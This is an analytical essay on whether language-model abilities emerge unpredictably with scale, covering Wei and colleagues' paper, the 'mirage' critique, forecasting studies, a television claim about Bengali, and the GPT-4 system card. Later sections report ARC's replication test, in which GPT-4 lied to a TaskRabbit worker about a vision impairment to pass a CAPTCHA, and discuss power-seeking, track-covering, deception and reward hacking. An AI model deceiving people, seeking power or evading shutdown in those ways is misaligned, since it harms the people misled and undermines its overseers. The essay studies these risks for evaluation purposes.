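One example is BIG-bench's arithmetic test, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion, about five times the size. The paper also counts an ability as present at low accuracy. Its table lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, although that model got only 8% of three-digit additions right.

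In the other example, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or its left-to-right training, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, also a left-to-right model, scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

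This is the closest the paper comes to a documented surprise. GPT-3's developers had published an explanation of the failure, and PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind, then succeeded without the change they had recommended. They had not forecast any score, so nobody can say how large the surprise was. Google also trained PaLM on different data from GPT-3's. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters, about a ninth as many, so the improvement between the two sizes could have been sudden or gradual.

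Wei and colleagues add that an ability doesn't always appear at the same model size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better data. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is safe just because earlier models of that size lacked some dangerous ability. This is a more practical warning about risk than anything the paper says about sudden jumps, but Wei and colleagues don't mention it in their passage on risk.

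### The passage on risk

The passage is three paragraphs long and has the heading "Emergent risks". It opens with the analogy that risks could emerge just as abilities have appeared in few-shot prompting without being explicitly included in pre-training. This uses "emergent" in the untargeted sense, because the analogy depends on what the training aimed at. The opening does not involve model size, which is the only criterion in the paper's definition.

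Wei and colleagues then write that truthfulness, bias and toxicity matter "whether or not they can be precisely characterized as 'emergent'" by that definition. Their reason is that research on emergent abilities encourages developers to build larger models, so the field should keep track of any risk that grows with size.

The findings that follow are mixed. Larger models did better on one test of gender bias in occupations. On BBQ, another bias test, bias could increase with model size when the context was ambiguous. Larger models could produce more toxic replies, though prompts with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour reduced this. They were also more likely to memorise their training data, but developers could reduce this by removing duplicates from the data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, larger GPT-3 models repeated more of them.

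The paper does not present any of these results as an example of emergence as it defines the term. Some rise with model size, and one improves. Wei and colleagues call only one result in the passage "emergent," and it is a favorable one. At 280 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

The meaning of "emergent" shifts in the third paragraph. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that emergent risks "also include" phenomena that might exist only in future models or "that have not yet been characterized in current language models". The first group still fits the scale-threshold sense, applied to models that nobody has built. The second fits the newly observed sense, applied to future observations, because the risk may already be there and somebody will notice it later. The passage therefore moves from risks that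 grow with scale to risks that nobody has yet described in any model, though an attentive reader can at least see from the words "also include" that the category is getting wider.

The passage covers risks that exist only in future models and risks that exist in current models but that nobody has looked for. For the first kind, a developer should test each new model as it arrives. For the second, the developer should go back and test the models that people already use. Wei and colleagues give backdoor vulnerabilities, inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as examples, but don't say which kind of risk each one is. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker can plant one in the training data of a small model as well as a large one. Deception is a behavior, while producing harmful content is a capability. The passage includes no measurements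 of these risks.

The paper expressly leaves open whether the known risks fit its definition of emergence, but its closing statement on broader impact omits this caution. The statement describes emergent abilities as "unpredictable in several ways" and as including emergent risks. Someone who read only the statement would think the paper had found risks that appear unpredictably as models get larger.

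### All-or-nothing scores

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that most of the published jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a scaling law in which the loss per token (a word, part of a word or a digit) is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability that the model gives to the right token is then

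p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is about p^L, where p is the chance that each token is right. A smooth rise in p can then produce a very steep rise in the score.

In the earlier example of three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Those scores imply an accuracy per digit of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, and a loss per digit of 1.54, 0.84 and 0.07. A power law drawn through the two smaller models predicts a loss of 0.11 at 175 billion parameters, which gives a score of about 72%. Adding the same number of percentage points for each doubling in size would have predicted only 32%.

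Someone who knew which curve to draw could therefore have learned a good deal about the 80% score from the earlier scores of 1% and 8%. But this calculation was made in hindsight, and it is sensitive to small errors. If the smallest model's true score were 2%, the prediction would fall to 56%, and if it were 0.5%, the prediction would rise to 81%. The prediction would also have been much harder to make from models below 6 billion parameters, which all scored under 1%.

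The weakest assumption is that a model gets each digit right or wrong independently of the others, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote "is not true". Carrying links the digits of a sum, and a model that has learned to carry will tend to get whole sums right. If digits were independent, a score of 8% could come from a model that gets each digit right 43% of the time. But it could also come from a model that gets 8% of sums entirely right and every digit of the rest wrong, so that its accuracy per digit is also 8%. If the model instead got two of the three digits right in every sum it failed, its accuracy per digit would be 69%. The final scores fit all three cases, so finding out whether accuracy per digit rose smoothly requires looking at the answers themselves.

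Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of symbols that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Some of the zeros in the earlier literature had therefore come from short tests. A model that guesses three digits at random is right once in a thousand tries, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 200 sums.

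But the four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni object that claims of emergence rest on curves with too few points, and their objection applies here too. The largest model is about 26 times the size of the next largest, and there are no results in between to show whether the curve is smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two methods. In a separate count, they used a formula that compares a curve's total rise with its typical step, and found signs of emergence under at most 5 of 39 scoring methods. Berti and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, object that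 this count used a very strict cutoff, and they deny that the claimed abilities "evaporate" under other scores.

The test on LaMDA is more convincing because it changes only the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer. Wei and colleagues had argued in 2022 that a lack of partial credit could not be the full explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks. But multiple-choice scoring gives no partial credit either, so on a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit.

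Schaeffer and colleagues concluded in the paper that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, but cautioned that nothing in their work should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford HAI that May, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable large models and blaming the mirage on "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper doesn't support that much reassurance. It offers good evidence that many jumps look gradual under another score, but an ability that develops gradually can still be dangerous, and people have to be tracking the right score to notice it.

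### Wei's reply

Wei answered the criticism on his blog in 2023, arguing mainly that people often want exactly what the all-or-nothing score measures. For example, the answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for 37 would be somewhat arbitrary and of little use. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic but less so for forecasting, because a measure that is useless for judging success can still provide a valuable warning.

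Wei accepts this. He writes that a smooth substitute measure would be "very significant" if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could do this. Researchers outside the Stanford team similarly told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the paper on metrics does not explain how to predict the jumps.

He also disputes that the smooth curves are always there. On a BIG-bench task that involves transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, he finds a large kink in the loss itself. In another of his examples, several scores that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply, and he doubts that any change of metric would make those curves look smooth. In reply to critics who blame the jumps on graphs with a logarithmic size axis, he says he redrew the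 arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. His only reply about the shortage of model sizes is the one mentioned earlier, that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve.

The dispute arises partly because Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether anything inside the model changes abruptly, while Wei asks whether the ability that people care about appears without warning. Both can be right, because scores for exact answers can rise sharply with scale even when the probabilities behind those answers do not. For anyone concerned with risk, the more useful question is whether measurements on small models can predict the important score on a large one, which Wei left open.

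### What later research has found about forecasting

According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Finnveden used GPT-3's results in 2020 to extrapolate how future models would do on several language tests, two years before Wei and colleagues published their definition of emergent abilities. The paper adds that researchers have paid less attention to predicting how the best models will perform than to predicting average performance, which is unfortunate because the best models are the ones that raise new risks.

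According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's abilities correlate more closely with its pre-training loss than with its number of parameters, and that an ability often appears once the loss falls below some threshold. Wei and colleagues had hinted at this by plotting exam scores against a measure of error on Wikipedia text. If the threshold is stable, a developer can use scaling laws to estimate which future model will cross it. But someone must first see a model cross the threshold, so the method is less useful for predicting the first model with a dangerous ability than for predicting later ones.

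Another approach tries to get around this problem. Researchers fine-tune smaller models on the task, which moves the point at which the ability appears, and then fit a law to how far it moves. They use the results to estimate what a larger model will do without fine-tuning. Researchers can only use this method for tasks they have already thought of.

These methods have not resolved the question. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, published in January 2026, states that reliably predicting performance on specific tasks "remains a challenge", even with carefully chosen scores. Wei's 2023 doubt is therefore weaker than it was, but it still has some force.

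The most impressive forecasts so far concern very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026), researchers trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting numbers, to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, forms first. Its timing predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The typical warning came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run.

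These researchers recorded every prediction before the data existed, so theirs is one of the few studies of emergence that measures surprise properly. They showed that an abrupt change can be predictable, but they studied a change during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The method also requires a named capability with a known precursor inside the network. Nobody has identified a component that reliably forms before a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack, for example.

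Later accounts have added suddenness to the original definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues for capabilities that "appear suddenly" once a model crosses a threshold, although their short definition doesn't include the word "suddenly". The addition matches their graphs, but it also means that a company can cite their paper for an ability that is merely absent in one model and present in the next, and many readers will think the company is claiming a sudden jump.

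### A model that had "picked up" Bengali

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* aired a segment on AI featuring Google executives. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the correspondent Scott Pelley calls emergent properties the most mysterious issue in AI and says some systems are "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". His example is a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

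Those last words are Pelley's. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told him that with very little prompting in Bengali, the model "can now translate all of Bengali". In the broadcast, this remark comes directly after Pelley's and seems to confirm it, but Manyika did not claim that the model had never seen the language.

The model was PaLM, and its training data did contain Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed to Google's own paper on the model. Bengali made up 0.026% of the data. The whole dataset had 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, PaLM was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali, equivalent to hundreds of books even at several tokens to a word. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested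 it. The broadcast gave no score. In a post quoted by AIwire (2023), she called the programme "painful to watch".

Google told BuzzFeed News that it had never claimed to have left Bengali out of PaLM's training. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions. He said it had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own". Post was using "emergent" in the untargeted sense, which is reasonable as far as the developers' aims go. His claim is much weaker than what viewers had heard, that the model had acquired a language absent from its training.

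Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a more specific claim at the company's developer conference in 2022, saying that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are sentences that appear together with their translations, so someone with access to PaLM's training data can check the claim.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), two of them at Google, used software to find passages of PaLM's training data that mixed English with another language, and then to pick out sentences that were translations of each other. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* reports more than 30 million such pairs across 44 languages, including Bengali, with at least thousands for each language. The researchers concluded that, for translation, none of these languages was new to the model. Pichai's statement was therefore wrong, though he may well have believed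 it, because nobody had put the translations there on purpose.

It is harder to determine how much of PaLM's skill came from the translations included in its training data by accident. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM without the translation pairs they had detected. For widely used languages, a model with 1 billion parameters lost 7.4 points on a standard measure of translation quality when it translated into English without examples in the prompt. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was only two or three points in several conditions. Larger models may depend less on ready-made translations, which would give Google's account some support. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the full 540-billion-parameter model, and their search could have missed many translations.

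They also found that people had been underestimating what PaLM could do. When they asked it to translate from English and wrote the target language's name in that language ("Français" instead of "French"), the share of replies in the right language rose from 69% to 97%, and quality improved greatly. They took the idea from the training data, where translations often carry such labels. The model had not changed, so the improvement is emergent only in the sense of being newly observed.

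Wei and colleagues had been more careful about languages than the television programme was. In 2022 they noted that answering questions in Persian seemed to require both a model of 62 billion parameters and PaLM's particular training data. A viewer who knew this might have asked Manyika how much Bengali was in the model's training data.

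## OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and its section on risky emergent behaviors

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described it in two documents published as a single file. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) deals mainly with performance, and the system card that follows it covers twelve areas of risk. Early in the report, OpenAI says it predicted some of GPT-4's results before training had finished. About fifty pages later, in section 2.9 of the system card, it warns that new and dangerous capabilities can emerge.

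Section 2.9 is titled "Potential for Risky Emergent Behaviors". It is named after the way a harm might arise, while most of the other risk areas are named after a harm or a topic, such as privacy, disinformation or weapons. Readers therefore need to know what "emergent" means to tell what the section covers, but OpenAI never defines the word.

### The opening paragraph

The section opens with the sentence "Novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models", for which OpenAI cites Anthropic's paper on predictability and surprise and Google's paper on emergent abilities. "More powerful" is an odd measure to use, because both papers compare models by their size or computing power, which a developer knows before testing anything. People usually call a model powerful because of what it can do, which would make the sentence nearly true by definition. The most sensible reading is the scale-threshold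 sense, that larger models can do things smaller ones can't. OpenAI doesn't claim in this sentence that capabilities rise steeply, although the cited papers contain many graphs that show steep rises.

OpenAI then lists the novel capabilities that worry it most: making and acting on long-term plans, gaining power and resources, and behaving in an increasingly "agentic" way. The works cited for the list, which include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are mostly arguments about what advanced systems might do. The list also mixes capabilities with tendencies, since being able to plan is a capability but power-seeking and agentic behaviour are at least partly tendencies. The section uses "behaviors" in its title, "capabilities" in its first sentence, and "risky emergent capabilities" in its last.

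OpenAI defines "agentic" systems as those that can, for example, focus on specific, measurable objectives, plan for the long term, and accomplish goals that nobody has concretely specified and that "have not appeared in training". It stresses that the word does not imply sentience. The condition that the goals have not appeared in training is the strictest form of the untargeted sense, and Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence for that form in any language model. But OpenAI makes this condition part of the meaning of "agentic" and still leaves "emergent" vague.

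The condition is also hard to apply. A request for a limerick about a particular tax form probably sets a goal that never appeared in training, and any competent chatbot can meet it. If the condition means that the training data contained nothing similar, outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI gives no details of how it built GPT-4's dataset. Even OpenAI had trouble keeping track of the dataset's contents. It discloses in a footnote to the technical report that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. Many of the published jumps in ability had come from BIG-bench tasks, so the accident also removed an obvious way to check whether GPT-4 fitted the pattern.

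The rest of the paragraph explains why power-seeking worries OpenAI. Money, computers and protection from being switched off would help an AI system with almost any objective, so the best plan for most objectives includes getting them. OpenAI adds in a footnote that this is true even if the objective mentions neither survival nor resources. The works it cites for this argument, which go back to 2008, are mostly about what an ideal planner would do. A developer can't learn from them at what size a language model will start to plan well enough for the argument to matter. If the argument is right, though, power-seeking is one of the least surprising things a capable agent could do, since people had been predicting it for fifteen years.

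OpenAI also claims that existing models can identify power-seeking as a useful strategy. Recognising that power is useful is very different from trying to get it. The cited paper is about using one language model to find faults in another, which seems an odd source for the claim. OpenAI may have meant to cite a later paper by the same first author, on testing models with questions that other models had written, which is also in the card's reference list.

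### The works cited as existing evidence

"Some evidence already exists of such emergent behavior in models," OpenAI writes, citing three works that were all at most about three months old when GPT-4 came out. Their ideas of what is emerging are quite different.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained only on text can infer what sort of person probably wrote a passage, including that person's beliefs and goals. The model makes this inference in predicting the next word, and it affects what the model writes next. For example, a model continuing a begging letter will do better if it has inferred that the writer wants money. This fits the untargeted sense, because the developers only trained the model to predict the next word. The claim doesn't depend on scale, and Andreas finds support for it even in models he calls error-prone.

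Andreas's argument is weak evidence for the behaviour on OpenAI's list. A model can represent a writer's goal without having a goal of its own, just as a novelist can portray a poisoner's motives without sharing them. Andreas concludes that language models can serve as "building blocks" for systems that act intentionally, which suggests that someone would still have to build those systems.

The second work is *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who ran the forecasting competitions that CSET describes. Steinhardt uses the sharp scaling sense of emergence, defining it as qualitative change that arises from increases in scale and calling emergent properties "by nature discontinuous". But he wrote the post to show how people can predict such changes, and he offers two rules of thumb. The first is that a capability will probably emerge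 if it would help a model achieve a lower training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complicated methods tend to replace simple ones as models and their training data grow.

The first rule fits arithmetic, since the training text contains sums and a model that can do them will predict that text better. Steinhardt admits that it fits less well with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The second rule explains that technique better, because small models tend to confuse themselves over several steps and do better when they answer straight away, while large models can benefit from writing the steps out.

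His most interesting argument is about deception, which he defines as misleading a human supervisor because this earns at least as much reward as doing the task. Suppose supervisors rate answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, and a deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. If the model escapes notice with probability p, deception earns 6.5p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 only if p is above about 91%. If the model's chance of escaping notice rose from 90% to 92%, it would therefore do better to switch from never deceiving to deceiving every time.

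In Steinhardt's example, a small, steady gain in skill could produce a sudden change in conduct. He expects the real change to be smoother, because the chance of getting caught varies from question to question. Still, his example is a better argument for section 2.9 than any that OpenAI gives there, because anyone who saw only smooth gains in capability would be wrongly reassured about the model's conduct.

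The example is hypothetical, however, and most of the post is about future models. Steinhardt gives a probability above 50% that deception and long-term optimisation will both lead to "reward hacking" in future models, which means earning a high reward in ways the designers didn't want. His evidence from existing models is milder. They repeat users' opinions back to them, a tendency that he says appears emergently at scale, and they show some basic signs of planning. His evidence for planning comes partly from Andreas, so two of OpenAI's three references overlap. He concludes that emergent risks "can be concretely predicted in at least some cases", but readers of section 2.9 could hardly tell this from the way OpenAI cites him.

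OpenAI cites the third work twice, once for the meaning of "agentic" and once as evidence. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should anticipate the harms of increasingly agentic systems. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. OpenAI's definition roughly follows three of these and leaves out directness of impact. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four, illustrates directness of impact by contrasting a chatbot, which may write malicious code that a person then runs, with an agent, which can hack a website itself.

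Directness of impact depends heavily on what people connect a model to, so it can change overnight even if the model does not. Agency, as Chan and colleagues describe it, therefore fits poorly with either of the senses of "emergent" that concern scale. Their work gives good reasons to anticipate harms and look for agentic behaviour, but little evidence that the behaviour has emerged.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

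Section 2.9 contains one new piece of evidence, a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC tested them for one form of power-seeking, the ability to "autonomously replicate and acquire resources", which would involve earning money, copying itself to new computers and making itself harder to shut down.

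A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that repeatedly carried out any commands the model wrote and added the results to the next prompt. The program also let the model reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this system, given a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could survive and spread from a cloud computing service. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a freely available language model on another server, making a sensible overall plan, covering the model's tracks on its current machine, and hiring people online for small jobs.

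ARC's own account of the test, published that month, shows how closely people supervised the model. ARC told GPT-4 in the prompt that it had the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. Researchers first asked the model for plans and judged whether they could work, then went through individual tasks with it step by step. The targets of the phishing emails had agreed to take part or worked for ARC. For some illegal or dangerous steps, ARC told the model that it had succeeded and watched what it did next. When the model failed, researchers sometimes corrected a mistake to see whether it would then succeed or fail in a new way.

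The test became famous for one task, in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When ARC had the model reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. According to ARC, a researcher copied the messages into TaskRabbit's chat and stood ready to take over.

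The exchange shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to serve a goal it had been given. It doesn't show that the model would seek power or deceive people without one. The lie fits the untargeted sense of "emergent", since OpenAI presumably never set out to teach GPT-4 excuses for failing a CAPTCHA, but human writing is full of excuses. OpenAI warns in the card's introduction that it cherry-picked its examples to illustrate particular concerns.

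The story spread without most of this context. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, filed the whole of section 2.9 as *Report 2839* (2023), under an incident titled "GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA". The model had claimed only to have trouble seeing the images. Someone who browses the database by title will learn of one successful lie but not that GPT-4 failed the test overall.

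OpenAI expresses varying confidence that GPT-4 could not replicate on its own. In the card's overview, it writes that the model is "probably not yet capable" of doing so. In section 2.9, it reports that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective" at it, based on preliminary experiments. It adds that a reliable judgement about the released version would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

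Both gaps make ARC's result less reassuring. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and extra training on these tasks might have improved its performance. The released version also had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in these areas had held back the earlier versions ARC tested.

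### Why the test says nothing about a sharp rise

To show that an ability is emergent in the sharp scaling sense, researchers would have to run the same tasks with the same loop on models of several sizes, and at least one would have to succeed. OpenAI reports ARC's results for GPT-4 only. ARC tested several versions of that model, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they differed in size, and the technical report omits GPT-4's size. ARC found that GPT-4 lacked the ability, so the result doesn't fit the scale-threshold sense either, which requires a larger model that has it.

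Testers also can't predict from a failure at one model size how larger models will perform. Suppose that replicating takes ten steps, that a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that is right half the time at each step will succeed in about one attempt in a thousand. At 80% per step it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A tester who recorded only complete successes would call the first model hopeless, although it might need only a fairly small improvement to reach 80% per step.

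ARC could look into this by correcting a mistake and letting the model continue, which shows how much of the task it can do. But the card gives no scores for the tasks, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 usually failed early or late in a task, or whether its predecessor, GPT-3.5, would have failed at the same step.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does compare GPT-4 with earlier models, and tends to describe trends. It calls GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities "not vastly superior to previous generations", though they continue a trend of making some steps of an attack cheaper. It expects GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading content because GPT-4 is better at related language tasks. OpenAI doesn't call either of these abilities emergent, and uses the word only for an area in which it made no comparison.

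### "Emergent" in the rest of the card

The word appears in several other places in the card's main text. The table leaves out repetitions of the section's title, and its last row contains a related warning without the word.

| Place in the card | What OpenAI writes | Closest sense | Evidence given there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "Risky emergent behaviors" are an example of GPT-4's capabilities | Unclear | None |
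| Overview | Future evaluations will focus on "risky emergent behaviors" | Unclear | None |
| Interactions with other systems | Testers should look for the "emergence" of harmful feedback loops, which have a "complex, emergent nature" | Interaction | Earlier research on pricing and recommendation systems |
| Conclusion | Safety assessments should cover "emergent risks" as models get more capable | Scale-threshold, and partly newly observed | None |
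| Conclusion | Tests should target capabilities that would be dangerous "if they emerged in future models" | Scale-threshold | None |
| Conclusion | Researchers should test for "risky emergent behaviors, such as situational awareness, persuasion, and long-horizon planning" | Unclear | None |
| Conclusion | Fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting could cause "capability jumps" in the same base model | None of the scale senses; newly observed comes closest | None |

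In the clearest passage, on feedback loops, OpenAI is concerned about pricing algorithms that end up colluding, recommendation systems that polarise their users, and banks that all rely on GPT-4's advice. The same section describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and other tools, and used them together to find a purchasable chemical similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI notes that someone could use the method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The result depended on both the model and the tools, which makes it a modest example of the interaction sense, but OpenAI doesn't call it emergent.

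Persuasion is an odd entry on the list of emergent behaviours because GPT-3 was already persuasive. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI cites research in which political appeals written by GPT-3 were nearly as effective as those written by people. Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, is a better candidate. ARC's tasks touched on it by requiring the model to identify weaknesses in its own situation, but OpenAI reports no result for that part.

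The card recommends two kinds of test for "emergent risks". Some should target known dangers that might appear in future models, and others should be "open-ended enough to detect unforeseen risks". This is sound advice, and it distinguishes known dangers from unforeseen ones, which Google's passage on emergent risks had not done.

The warning about "capability jumps" raises the most problems for section 2.9. If fine-tuning or a new way of prompting can suddenly improve a released model, developers can't treat a test of that model as final. OpenAI recommends that they account for this explicitly in their safety testing. ARC's loop included chain-of-thought reasoning, but ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, so its test covered only one of the two methods OpenAI names. The warning also weakens the emphasis on "more powerful models" in the section's first sentence, because the danger can grow while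 the base model stays the same.

### The forecasts at the front of the file

In the technical report, OpenAI describes three results that are relevant to whether a model's abilities can surprise its developer. Two are successful forecasts, and the third is an example of something "hard to predict".

Adjusting a very large training run by trial and error is impractical, so OpenAI designed its methods to behave predictably at different scales, which let it forecast GPT-4's results from smaller models. It first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however much computing power one used. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the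 prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

The second forecast is more relevant to risk, because it concerned something the model can do. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model must write a short function in the language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI fitted the formula

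−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k),

where E is the average over a group of problems and α and k are positive constants. In other words, take the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, average the results and change the sign. The number that comes out should shrink by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in computing power.

A rule this smooth can still produce a dramatic rise in the pass rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the left-hand side by 54%, and that the smallest model typically solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand. Successive models would then have pass rates of about 0.1%, 4%, 23%, 50%, 73% and 86%. Someone who knew the formula could have predicted the last figure from the first two, even though on a graph the ability would look nearly absent in the first two models and then rise sharply.

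OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The report's chart shows the third-easiest group, with 23 problems, for which the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. This is a surprise by the strict standard, because OpenAI had recorded its prediction beforehand. OpenAI doesn't report how large the shortfall was.

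A serious limit of the method is that OpenAI could use it only on problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This is because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which can't be estimated when the measured rate is zero. It therefore can't predict an ability that small models truly lack. But many abilities that look absent may only be rare, and forecasters can still apply the method to those if they collect enough attempts.

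Rogers and Luccioni object that OpenAI knew the target of these forecasts in advance and had worked to make its scaling predictable. Their objection is rather encouraging for safety, because it suggests that predictability depends partly on effort, and a developer could put the same effort into forecasting a dangerous ability. Programming problems are easy to start with because a computer can grade thousands of attempts. ARC's tasks needed a researcher at every step, so a comparable forecast of autonomous replication would first require a way to score partial success with little human work.

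OpenAI's example of unpredictability was hindsight neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. If a man accepts a 95% chance of losing $100 for a 5% chance of winning $10, and wins, the right answer is still that he made a bad decision. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

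Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong. But OpenAI doesn't report having made a forecast for this task, so the example shows that the trend changed direction but not how much this surprised anyone. OpenAI also notes that other researchers had recently found a similar reversal, so a forecaster who knew of that finding might have allowed for one. The chart compares only five models, from different generations, so it can't show how abruptly the change came. Judging bets correctly is also an improvement, and very different from the power-seeking that concerns OpenAI in the card.

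OpenAI writes that accurate predictions of future capabilities are important for safety. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training its next large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. However, Section 2.9 contains no forecast of when a model might be able to replicate, or of how GPT-4 would do on ARC's tasks.

### How people read section 2.9 in 2023

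In online discussions after the release, some readers interested in AI safety criticised the test as too weak. One said it was unfortunate that ARC could not fine-tune the model, because this made the test less valid. Another asked how many prompts ARC had tried, and thought the first model to escape would probably have help from a malicious programmer who refined the prompts and supplied the strategy. ARC's result provides little evidence about that case. Even a defender of the work conceded that such tests did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and saw them mainly as practice for the organisations involved.

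Others thought the test was reckless. If ARC didn't know whether GPT-4 could copy itself, they argued, it should not have let the model deal with unsuspecting people or run commands on a cloud server. Defenders replied that many people already had access to GPT-4 with much less supervision, and that OpenAI was about to release it to the public anyway. That answer is persuasive for GPT-4, which turned out to be bad at the tasks, but less so for a model that might be good at them. The critics were mostly worried about the precedent the test set.

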